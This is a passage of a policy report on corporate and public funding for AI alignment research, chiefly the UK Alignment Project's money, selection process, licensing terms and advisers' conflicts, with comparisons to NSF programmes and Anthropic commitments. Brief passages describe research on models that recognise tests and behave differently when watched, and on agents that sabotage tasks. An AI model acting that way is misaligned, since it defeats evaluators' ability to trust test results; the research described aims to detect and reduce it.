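A newer fund could be far larger than any of these. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on 18 October that the company would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. The board may add a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, for example, growth to $1.5 trillion would let the board raise the fund's stake from 5% to 7%, increasing its value from $50 billion to $105 billion.

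Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026), which makes a 5% stake worth about $75 billion. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that the stake is about 847 million shares, worth roughly $80 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell 13% on the second. On paper, the fund's stake lost about $11 billion that day, about 300 times the budget of the Alignment Project.

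Stockholder approval has not been publicly confirmed. The day after the listing, ABC News still wrote that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" the 5%, and Faisal noted that the company had given nothing yet. If stockholders have not yet voted, they are unlikely to refuse, because the founders can probably carry the vote on their own. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that a company belonging to its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters from just before the listing was complete. The board decides whether to add more shares later. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses most of the board's members.

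The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which makes it a company programme, unlike the founders' personal pledges to give away most of their shares or the OpenAI Foundation. An American charity must use its assets for charitable purposes and can't hand them back to a donor, but a limited liability company has no such duty unless its own rules create one. Anthropic says it chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, and it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the recipients and governance were undecided.

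Anthropic has committed 5% of its stock to a new public benefit fund but has not set aside any of it for alignment research. It suggested using the money for large donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers who lose out because of AI. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) described the purpose as supporting non-profits, communities and research into AI's economic impact. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to economic questions of this kind, about eight times the estimated cost of its fellowship.

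This is a little surprising, because Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* puts solving the technical problems of AI safety first among its five goals. Anthropic says safety research belongs inside the company because it has commercial as well as public value. That is a fair reason for keeping Anthropic's own research out of the fund, but a poor one for leaving out other people's, especially theoretical work that no company expects to profit from. Nothing in the announced plan prevents the fund from supporting such work through a non-profit, though for now this is only a possibility. One percent of the fund's shares would be worth about $750 million, some twenty times the size of the Alignment Project.

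### The programmes compared

The table leaves out Meta and xAI, which have no known programme. "Not stated" means the company's public descriptions of the programme do not make the terms clear.

| Programme | Amount | Who selects | What recipients get | Publication and ownership | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $125,000 per US fellow (estimate) | Anthropic | Stipend, computing, mentor | Public output is the aim; ownership not stated | Active; next cohort in January |
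| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Not stated | Anthropic | API credits | Users own outputs, with limits on building rival models | Active in July |
| Anthropic's call for third-party evaluations | Not stated | Anthropic | Money, contact with its experts | Not stated | Described as active in July |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | OpenAI | Grants of $100,000 to $2 million; student fellowships of $150,000 | Not stated | Ended after one round |
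| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not stated | OpenAI | Stipend, computing, mentor, API credits | Fellows must produce a substantial output; ownership not stated | Pilot under way |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 each | OpenAI | API credits | Not stated | No known closure |
| Google Academic Research Awards | Varies | Google | Cash for universities | Unrestricted gift | General programme |
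| Microsoft's Accelerating Foundation Models Research | Varies | Microsoft | Model access through Azure | Not stated | Unclear |
| Amazon Research Awards | Varies | Amazon | Cash and cloud credits | Unrestricted gift | General programme |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million at first | Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum | Grants averaging about $450,000 in the latest round | Not stated | Probably winding down |
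| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion at listing | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Approval unconfirmed; nothing paid by late November |

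## How did the UK's Alignment Project combine public and company contributions?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets the money in their own programmes. Both companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, but AISI, a government body, designed and runs the process for choosing who gets that funding. The research's independence depends on the rules AISI gave applicants and on some facts it has not published.

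### From £15 million to £27 million

AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. It had nine launch partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Two were companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Four were public bodies: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), UK Research and Innovation, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The other three were Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing resources, and companies working on alignment could seek venture capital.

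The government's reasons were partly economic. It described a lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and alignment research as a way to remove that barrier. The AI companies that contributed shared this interest, since they also want more people to use AI.

The project's £15 million was a substantial sum for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at $20 million and compared it with the roughly $12 million that Coefficient Giving had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $168 million for that year covers much more than alignment. But ARIA, one of the project's partners, already had a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

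In February 2026, at the close of the AI Impact Summit in India, British ministers announced another £12 million and six more partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, almost half of the new money. AISI announced the first 60 grants at the same time, and this timing matters for judging OpenAI's influence. The new money brought the total to £27 million. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn still called this "a rounding error" compared with the sums going into AI development.

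### Who gave what

Only three contributions have published amounts.

| Contributor | Joined | Form | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Cash | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| AWS | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Cash for Canadian projects | C$1 million (about £550,000) |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing | None |
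| Microsoft | February 2026 | "Funding" or "support" | None |
| AISI and other British public bodies | July 2025 | Not broken down | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Not broken down | None |
| Foundations and private funds | Both dates | Grants or investment | None |

These three amounts total about £11 million, so the sources of at least £16 million are undisclosed. The announcements don't give AISI's own contribution, so we can't work out from them how much of the programme was funded with public money.

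OpenAI's grant is the best documented. OpenAI says the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer it. AISI also lists Renaissance Philanthropy itself as a backer, but it is unclear whether the non-profit made a separate contribution or only does this administrative work.

Anthropic's contribution is less clear. Transformer and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* both reported that Anthropic would provide computing alongside AWS. The government's launch announcement quoted Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, in support of the project, but it gave a figure for AWS and not for Anthropic, and didn't specify what kind of computing Anthropic would provide. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, AISI later offered grantees API credits as well as cloud credits. Anthropic sells access to its models rather than to cloud computers, so its contribution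 may be the API credits. This is a guess, since OpenAI and Microsoft could supply them too.

Microsoft's contribution is also unknown, but its rough upper limit is £6.4 million. That is what remains of the £12 million AISI announced in February after subtracting OpenAI's grant, and it includes the contributions of four other new partners. The limit does not apply if Microsoft gave credits that AISI did not count.

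The launch total probably left out AWS's computing credits. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) listed them as an addition to the £15 million, and AISI told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute among successful proposals, which sounds like money. However, the Government of Canada (2025) put the total at £15.9 million and described it as an investment from a coalition that included AWS, which is only known to have given credits. There is less evidence about whether the later £27 million total includes computing, though AISI described it in February as supporting people, time, computing and collaboration.

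The companies' share of the £27 million depends a good deal on whether that total includes £5 million of AWS credits. OpenAI gave about 21% of the total. If the credits are included, OpenAI gave about 25% of the rest, and OpenAI and AWS together gave 39% of the total. Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions would raise the companies' share further if AISI counted them.

Official statements differ on whether £27 million is a maximum or a minimum. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m", an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI later wrote that it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round. The difference may only be loose wording.

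### A pooled fund with separate pockets

Canada earmarked its C$1 million for Canadian research, and CIFAR distributed it through its own research programme rather than through a single account shared by all the partners. Brooks reported that each of the four Canadian projects would get C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000, which leaves enough to extend two of the four.

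The conditions for applicants could differ by funder. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for projects in the programme generally. It also told applicants that only certain funders would accept proposals from for-profit companies. In *How to apply*, it warned that other funders might issue grant agreements with different terms from its own.

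The Alignment Project is therefore partly a pooled fund and partly a shared application process for several funders. This arrangement let Canada join without sending taxpayers' money abroad, and researchers had to write only one application. But a grantee's independence may depend on which partner pays for the project, and AISI has published no list that matches contributors to projects.

### How AISI chose the projects

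AISI first asked applicants for an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would produce and 200 on the budget. University researchers, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. AISI's research sponsors, who are experts in the field, judged the proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five.

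AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping to improve the proposal. The sponsor might suggest a narrower question, point out a weakness in the method or ask for a more realistic budget. A separate panel assessed the finished applications and made recommendations to a selection board, which took the final decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because people are likely to favour a proposal they have helped to write.

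| Stage | Who judged | Proposals remaining | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | – | More than 800 | – |
| Shortlist | AISI's research sponsors | 101 | About 13% |
| Award | Independent panel, then selection board | 60 | 59% |

At most 7.5% of applicants got a grant, though those who reached the shortlist had better than even odds. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage, before the independent panel saw any applications. Any protection the panel gave against bias therefore applied only to the other 41 rejections.

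AISI also planned a fast first stage, with applications closing on 10 September 2025 and the shortlist announced a week later. With 800 proposals, that schedule would have required reading more than 100 a day. AISI set the dates before it knew how many people would apply, and may have taken longer. Short proposals and a tight schedule tend to favour applicants whose names and ideas the reviewers already know, though there is no evidence on whether that happened here.

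UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed practical use as one of five assessment criteria, and under it asked applicants to consider how their research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. This is sensible in a programme that wants developers to adopt its results, but it could count against a project that is mainly useful to a company's critics.

If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. If £5 million of that was AWS credits, the average was about £367,000 plus the credits. But the Canadian grants were worth only about £90,000 a year each, while the programme's largest grants could reach £1 million. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the successful projects were in only eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

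### What some of the grantees study

One of the grants went to a team at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, which studies test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The problem resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised official tests and reduced pollution only during them. If an AI model behaves differently in tests than with customers, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves with customers. The team plans to measure test awareness, deliberately build models that have it so that others can study it, and find ways to reduce it. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), the grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, and the results will be open-source.

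This project could be inconvenient for the companies that contribute to the programme, because the Tübingen team might show that some of the safety test results OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models are unreliable. Its inclusion among the 60 projects is evidence that contributors did not keep awkward subjects out, but the evidence is modest because the institute names DSIT as the source of the money, so no company had to knowingly fund the project.

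Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. That result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At a rate of one in a million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 dangerous failures daily. Statisticians in other fields handle such problems with methods like importance sampling, in which they deliberately test the conditions where failure is most likely and then correct the estimate for having done so. Jiang's project will apply standard rare-event methods to language models, which would also let regulators compare two models that both look perfect in ordinary tests.

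Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, is studying what models learn from their data. This is hard to check with text from the web because nobody knows the full set of patterns behind it. Kahn will use simulated data from high-energy physics. The researchers know the quantities that generated this data, so they can check whether a model has found them or has only learned to imitate the output. The work is some way from any commercial product, so a company might not do it itself.

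### Could contributors influence the selection?

Under AISI's 2025 guidance, every funder in the coalition could review and score full applications by its own criteria, and final funding decisions would take these reviews into account. AISI described this slightly more narrowly in its answers to applicants' questions, writing that certain funders might use additional scoring methods. As part of background checks, AISI and its partners also reserved the right to remove applicants who did not supply satisfactory information about themselves.

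These rules fall short of arm's-length funding, and they applied to companies too. But when OpenAI joined, it said its grant did not influence the existing selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the programme could fund in that round.

The timing largely reconciles the two. Shortlisted applicants had to submit full proposals by 15 October 2025, and AISI planned to tell them the outcome between 5 and 19 November. The ELLIS Institute announced its grant on 10 February 2026, more than a week before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. At least some decisions were therefore final before OpenAI was publicly involved. OpenAI could have scored proposals alongside the other funders only by taking part privately some months earlier, and there is no sign that it did.

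The numbers are also consistent with OpenAI's account. At the average award of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and left 68 shortlisted proposals unfunded. OpenAI's £5.6 million was enough for about 12 of those. AISI could have used it to fund the next proposals in the panel's ranking, in which case OpenAI increased the number of grants without affecting the ranking.

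But a late arrival does not completely rule out influence. Companies negotiate large grants before they announce them, and it is not public when talks with OpenAI began. A contributor could choose which projects to fund from a list of proposals that were, in OpenAI's phrase, "already-vetted". OpenAI's statement that it did not influence the process seems to exclude this. AISI could settle this by publishing the panel's ranking, or at least by saying which projects OpenAI funds and who assigned its money to them.

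Another advantage of OpenAI's late arrival was that researchers who wrote proposals in September 2025 did not know it would help fund them, so they had no reason to choose topics that would please it.

None of this applies to Anthropic or AWS. Both were partners from the first day, applicants knew it, and both had the same published right to score proposals as the other funders. It is not known whether either company used that right. They may have had little need to, because both gave computing, and a company can provide credits without judging the research they support. AISI promised applicants more detail on how it would allocate AWS's credits, so there was a separate process for allocating those. City AM wrote at the launch that the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence, and the published rules do not resolve those questions for these two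 companies.

Companies can also affect a programme's direction through ideas. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI set out questions for each discipline and invited applicants to look at lists from other organisations, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Google DeepMind has not contributed to the project, so this was not a favour to contributors. Frontier developers employ many of the field's leading researchers, so any list of good questions will borrow from them. AISI also accepted proposals outside its priority areas.

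### The terms grantees accepted

Grantees own any intellectual property they develop. In exchange, the Alignment Project gets a licence to use it anywhere in the world without paying royalties. AISI described the licence as "irrecoverable", presumably meaning irrevocable, and as sub-licensable, so the project can pass the same rights on to others.

Suppose a university team writes software that detects when an AI agent is sabotaging its task. The team can sell licences to frontier developers, because the project's licence is not exclusive. But the project could also give OpenAI a free sub-licence, and under the terms AISI described, it would not need the team's consent. A good argument for allowing this in safety research is that a useful safeguard should reach every developer quickly, without being delayed by a patent or a university's price.

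AISI has not suggested that contributors have any special claim to sub-licences. The clause allows it to offer them to all developers, as part of the research's public benefit, or only to contributors. If only contributors got them, a company could recover some of its contribution in free technology, which would give it a private incentive to help pay for a public good. The choice matters most for software and patented inventions, since anyone can already use the ideas in a published theorem.

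The rules on publication are less definite. At AISI's webinar in August 2025, applicants asked whether they would need funders' approval to publish. AISI said it would probably decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the funding source and type of project. It added that ordinary grant rules would generally apply, but that applicants should clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results.

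For a researcher with a government grant, this may be little more than a courtesy. It is more worrying if the funder is a company and the result concerns that company's model. The guidance gave applicants no general right to publish, and the terms of OpenAI's funding are not public. No contributor is known to have delayed or blocked a grantee's paper, and the Tübingen team plans to release everything, which suggests that at least some grantees expect no difficulty publishing.

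AISI keeps some control after the award. It normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on their progress, and the research sponsor typically holds a monthly call with them. If a grantee cannot complete a project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Grantees cannot negotiate the standard agreement for grants from DSIT and AISI. Such conditions are common in public research funding, and they protect taxpayers from paying for work that is never done. They also mean that grantees have to maintain a reasonable working relationship with AISI throughout the project. AISI itself needs the cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

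Grantees may take money from other sources if they declare it, and AISI did not exclude AI companies from those sources. A laboratory could therefore hold an Alignment Project grant and a direct grant from a frontier developer for the same research.

Instead of a grant, for-profit applicants might receive investment from private funders in the coalition in return for shares. British subsidy law was one reason to offer investment, since a business that had already received more than £315,000 in certain kinds of public support over three years might not qualify for a grant. Investment can also support a company for longer than a one-year project.

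Investing in a start-up creates a conflict of interest that a grant does not. If the start-up makes tools for monitoring AI models, frontier developers are probably its best customers, and its investors lose money if it offends those developers. AISI warned that projects with venture capital might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information. It is unclear whether any of the 60 projects took venture capital. In February 2026, the government listed grants, computing and mentoring as the programme's support but did not mention investment, although AISI's own description still included investment in August.

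### The advisers' other roles

AISI named seven expert advisers at the launch. Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar work at American universities, Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter and Yoshua Bengio have the other roles that overlap most with the project.

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board. His board seat was of little concern in July 2025, when OpenAI had no part in the project. OpenAI has been one of the main contributors since February 2026, so Kolter now advises a programme funded partly by a company he helps direct. Transformer mentioned his board seat when the project launched, but the UK government listed only his university post, even when it announced OpenAI's grant.

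Bengio founded LawZero, one of the 60 grantees. When AISI announced the grants, it disclosed his connection with LawZero but did not mention that he was also one of its advisers. The announcement also does not give the size of LawZero's award.

How serious these conflicts are depends on what the advisers do. UK AISI says they guide the project's direction and research focus. The government went further in February, saying that the advisory board led the project. Neither description includes choosing grantees, and AISI's account of the selection process mentions only the research sponsors, the assessment panel and the selection board. But the guidance does not name the members of the panel or the selection board, so an adviser may have sat on one of them.

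AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It has not explained how it did so in particular cases, such as who stepped aside when LawZero's proposal was reviewed. Stepping aside from a vote would solve only part of the problem, because an adviser who helps decide which questions are important can make an associate's proposal look more relevant before anyone scores it.

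There is still a good case for the LawZero grant. Bengio has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and LawZero is one of the few organisations designing a complete alternative to today's AI agents. The field is small, and most of its few senior experts run laboratories or advise companies. If AISI had excluded every adviser's organisation, it would have lost either good advice or good proposals. Kolter's case differs because OpenAI is giving money rather than receiving it. The risk is that he might favour topics useful to OpenAI, but there is no evidence that he has.

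Another conflict appeared in 2026 at ARIA, one of the project's public backers, when its chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". She described the new job as a global lobbying role in the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing, and whether some conflicts are too large to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. The letter was about ARIA in general and did not mention the Alignment Project, whose first grants were already under way. But ARIA and Anthropic are both partners in the project, so Clifford now has a role at both a public contributor and a company contributor.

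### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it promised to open applications for another round that summer. The government repeated the promise, and AISI also posted it on its list of priority areas. By August, AISI had replaced that notice with a statement that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

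AISI gave no reason for the decision. Another round could be harder to staff because Geoffrey Irving, who spoke for the project at its launch as AISI's chief scientist, now leads Resolution. It may also seem less urgent, since Resolution has more than four times as much money as the Alignment Project. The government also reorganised its departments during the year, and by September the AI minister no longer answered for DSIT. Either change could have delayed a large grant programme, but no public statement connects them with the decision. A general lack of money seems a less likely reason, since the Treasury announced extra funding for AISI in October.

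The change disappointed unsuccessful applicants, since AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and try again. It also postponed a useful test of the rules, because a second round would have been the first with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners before applications opened. OpenAI could no longer have cited joining late as evidence that it had no influence.

It is too early to judge the research. Projects were to last six months to two years, with one year as the default, so many that started in early 2026 will still be running at the end of the year. The Tübingen grant lasts until about 2028. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, which runs to late October 2026, includes no overview of grantees' results. Each grantee must send AISI a final report on its findings, but the guidance contains no commitment to publish these reports.

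## How have other public programmes taken contributions from AI companies?

The Alignment Project's published rules allowed every funder, including companies, to score full proposals. Six years earlier, in 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities, had taken Amazon's money on stricter terms. The two joined to fund research on fairness in AI, and each would give up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Fairness researchers ask, for instance, whether speech recognition works equally well for people with different accents, and how to fix it if it doesn't.

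### Amazon's terms with the National Science Foundation

The first call for proposals, the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019), carried both organisations' logos. It offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects of up to three years. Topics included explaining AI systems' decisions, detecting bias, and proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. It is unclear who drafted the list, but Amazon must have had some influence over the subject, since it could have declined to contribute and NSF wrote in the call that building fair AI was an important part of Amazon's work.

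NSF alone chose the projects. Amazon could not take part in NSF's peer review, observe it or read the proposals. NSF gave the company only totals, such as the number of proposals submitted and the number that received each rating. After choosing the winners, NSF sent Amazon their names, institutions and NSF budgets so that Amazon could pay its share.

Amazon did not give its money to NSF, however. Each winning team received an NSF grant and a separate contract or gift from Amazon, and learned how the two had split the cost only after winning. Amazon could ask the team for reports, calls and site visits, and could manage its agreement with the team at its discretion. Although Amazon had no say over who won, it had a continuing relationship with every winning team, within limits set by NSF. Amazon's staff could advise a project only with the researchers' consent, nobody had to follow the advice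 or use Amazon's software, and NSF did not pass its own project reports to the company.

The terms on intellectual property gave Amazon more. Researchers had to publish their results promptly and release their code under a permissive licence, which lets anyone build the code into a product without publishing the rest of the product. NSF and Amazon generally ruled out licences such as the GPL, under which a company that distributes a modified version must share its changes. These rules suited Amazon's competitors as well as Amazon, but the patent terms favoured Amazon. A university could patent an invention, but it had to let NSF and Amazon use the invention anywhere for free and pass the same rights to others, whereas a competitor might have had to pay for a licence. A voluntary fund needs to give contributors an advantage of this kind if companies are to keep paying into it.

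By the programme's last call for proposals, *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021), the National Science Foundation had added a rule that people who worked or consulted for Amazon could take part only if their main job was elsewhere and they applied in that role. For example, a professor who advised Amazon one day a week could still win a grant.

The final round of the National Science Foundation (NSF) programme with Amazon on fairness in artificial intelligence supported 13 projects, according to Amazon Science, the company's research website. NSF has since archived the programme. Its public list of awards shows only NSF's share of each budget, according to the agency's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. Readers therefore cannot use the list to check whether projects with more Amazon money reached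 different conclusions.

### Benkler's criticism and the reply

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised the arrangement in a 2019 *Nature* commentary. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), he saw it as part of a wider effort by technology companies to shape the debate on AI ethics. His other examples were Facebook's funding of an ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and an ethics board that Google had already abandoned.

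Benkler argued that organisations working to make AI fair must be publicly funded, peer reviewed and open to scrutiny. He wanted more public money for independent research because he doubted that companies could fill the gap "without corrupting the process". He also wanted governments to demand that companies share data through protected databases open to publicly funded researchers. Governments, he argued, should also limit companies' participation in policy panels. He called government an "indispensable counterweight to industry power" in comments to *Wired*, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019).

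In a reply to AIwire, NSF repeated that Amazon had no role in selection, that the results would be open, and that researchers decided whether to involve Amazon's staff. It also defended such partnerships in general, saying they bring practical problems to universities, give students contact with industry and help published results reach the market sooner.

NSF had a good answer on selection, since a company that never sees a proposal can't reject it for being inconvenient. But the reply did not address the choice of subject, which is made before any proposal exists. NSF had written in the call that funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That aim suits Amazon but would be odd for a researcher who suspects that some systems shouldn't be in use at all. There is also some evidence on the other side, because NSF named face recognition in the 2021 call as one of the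 technologies that needed more research on fairness, and Amazon sold face recognition software.

Under Benkler's alternative, the programme would have paid for about half as much research unless Congress had replaced Amazon's $10 million. Cost is a weaker objection to his proposal on data, since a government can require access to data without buying it.

### What carries over to alignment

Fairness researchers and alignment researchers may both find faults in products that their funder sells. An agency can keep a frontier developer out of peer review as easily as NSF kept Amazon out. It can also pay researchers to study the limits of current methods, as NSF did.

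The separation is harder to maintain once the research begins. A fairness team can do much of its work with public data and models it has trained itself, so it has little need to talk to Amazon. An alignment team that wants to study an unreleased model needs the developer's permission and often its engineers' help, even if the developer had no part in choosing which projects to fund.

NSF's openness rules would also need changing for an alignment programme. NSF told researchers to publish all their results promptly and not to give Amazon any information they did not intend to share widely. But an alignment team that finds a reliable way to switch off a model's safeguards should tell the developer first and give it time to fix the problem before publishing. An alignment programme therefore needs an exception for dangerous findings, though a developer could try to use it to delay findings that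 are merely embarrassing. This was less of a problem for NSF and Amazon because describing an unfair loan algorithm rarely makes it more dangerous.

### The National AI Research Resource

Other companies have given public programmes the use of their products instead of money. The main American example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which researchers and teachers can apply for computing, data and models. A federal task force had recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years, but Congress had little interest in spending more, Axios (2024) reported. NSF instead began a two-year pilot in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 outside partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*.

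The table gives the main companies' commitments to the pilot, as listed by the National Science Foundation.

| Company | Contribution | Limit on topic |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | None stated |
| Microsoft | $20 million in compute credits, plus access to models, including OpenAI's | None stated |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
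| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and teaching at historically Black and minority-serving institutions |
| Amazon Web Services | Compute credits for at least 20 research projects | None stated |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Climate change |
| Meta | Collaboration with researchers | Work on its Llama models |
| Google | Software licences, data tools, and help with competitions and attempts to make models fail | None stated |
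| IBM | Datasets and tests, some for AI safety and trust | Set by what the datasets contain |

Including those from smaller partners, the contributions with a published price total about $57 million. At the rate the task force proposed, Congress would have spent roughly $870 million in two years. The companies' support helped the pilot start sooner, but it was no substitute for the resource the task force had proposed.

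Very little of what AI companies contributed to the pilot was for alignment. Anthropic offered access only for climate research, so its contribution did nothing for alignment, despite the company's emphasis on safety. OpenAI's $1 million in credits covered alignment, but also evaluations and effects on society, so alignment may have received only a small part. OpenAI's restriction still helped the field, because the far larger number of researchers in chemistry or medicine could otherwise have used up the credits. Earmarking gives a public agency less freedom in how it uses a contribution, but it can reserve support for a small field.

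NSF handles applications through a common portal and coordinates who gets which resources. Companies could still influence the process in smaller ways. On its page about the pilot, Microsoft set out its own research directions and eligibility details for the $20 million in credits. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, offered its experts' time to help with "project selection, definition and success". This could mean helping researchers choose a manageable project. It could also mean helping officials choose among applicants, which would give Cerebras more influence than Amazon had in the fairness programme.

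A typical use of the credits has little to do with any company's reputation. The National Science Foundation's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that University of Michigan researchers used NVIDIA's and Microsoft's computers and OpenAI's models to look for better materials for storing energy. Nobody has an obvious reason to favour one battery material over another. The conflict of interest would be greater for a team that used OpenAI's credits to test whether OpenAI's models were safe, which is the kind of research the company's $1 million was for.

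NAIRR has continued beyond its pilot. It has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, and NSF now counts 28 partners outside government. In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). NSF intends to keep relying on technology companies for part of the resource. One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", which overlaps with alignment, but its overview doesn't give the number of projects on each subject.

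### Anthropic's agreement with Australia

A government can also deal with one company directly, as Australia did when it signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 31 March 2026. Anthropic agreed to share what it learns about its models' abilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute, take part in joint safety and security evaluations, and collaborate on research with Australian universities (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it has similar arrangements with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, which give governments early access and technical information.

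Early access could help alignment researchers, but Anthropic announced no money for alignment research. Its AUD$3 million was in API credits for four institutions, mostly for medical research and computing education. For example, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research will use Claude to study how genetic differences cause disease. The credits are part of Anthropic's own AI for Science programme.

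Anthropic has since given credits to many more scientists on the same basis. In October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partners around the world. The programme has supported hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics, but this generous support for science doesn't replace a programme for alignment.

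Besides research, the Australian agreement covers sharing Anthropic's data on how people use AI at work. Anthropic also said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy in Australia, and it was about to open an office in Sydney. The government may therefore want Anthropic's investment while its safety institute examines Anthropic's models. No evidence has emerged that this has affected an evaluation, but an institute would find it easier to report a serious fault if it were strictly separate from the ministries that seek investment.

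### The Genesis Mission

In October 2026, Anthropic committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, its largest commitment to a public research programme. The commitment is about four times the Alignment Project's total budget and has no announced connection with alignment research.

The Genesis Mission is a U.S. Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI. Within ten years, the department wants American scientists and engineers to be twice as productive and their work to have twice the impact (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Its main subjects are energy, basic discoveries and national security, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). When Anthropic announced an earlier partnership with the department, it listed energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. National security work might include some testing of AI systems, but nothing in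 these lists commits anyone to studying whether AI does what its makers intend. American universities that want federal money for such research have to seek it from programmes such as AI Forge.

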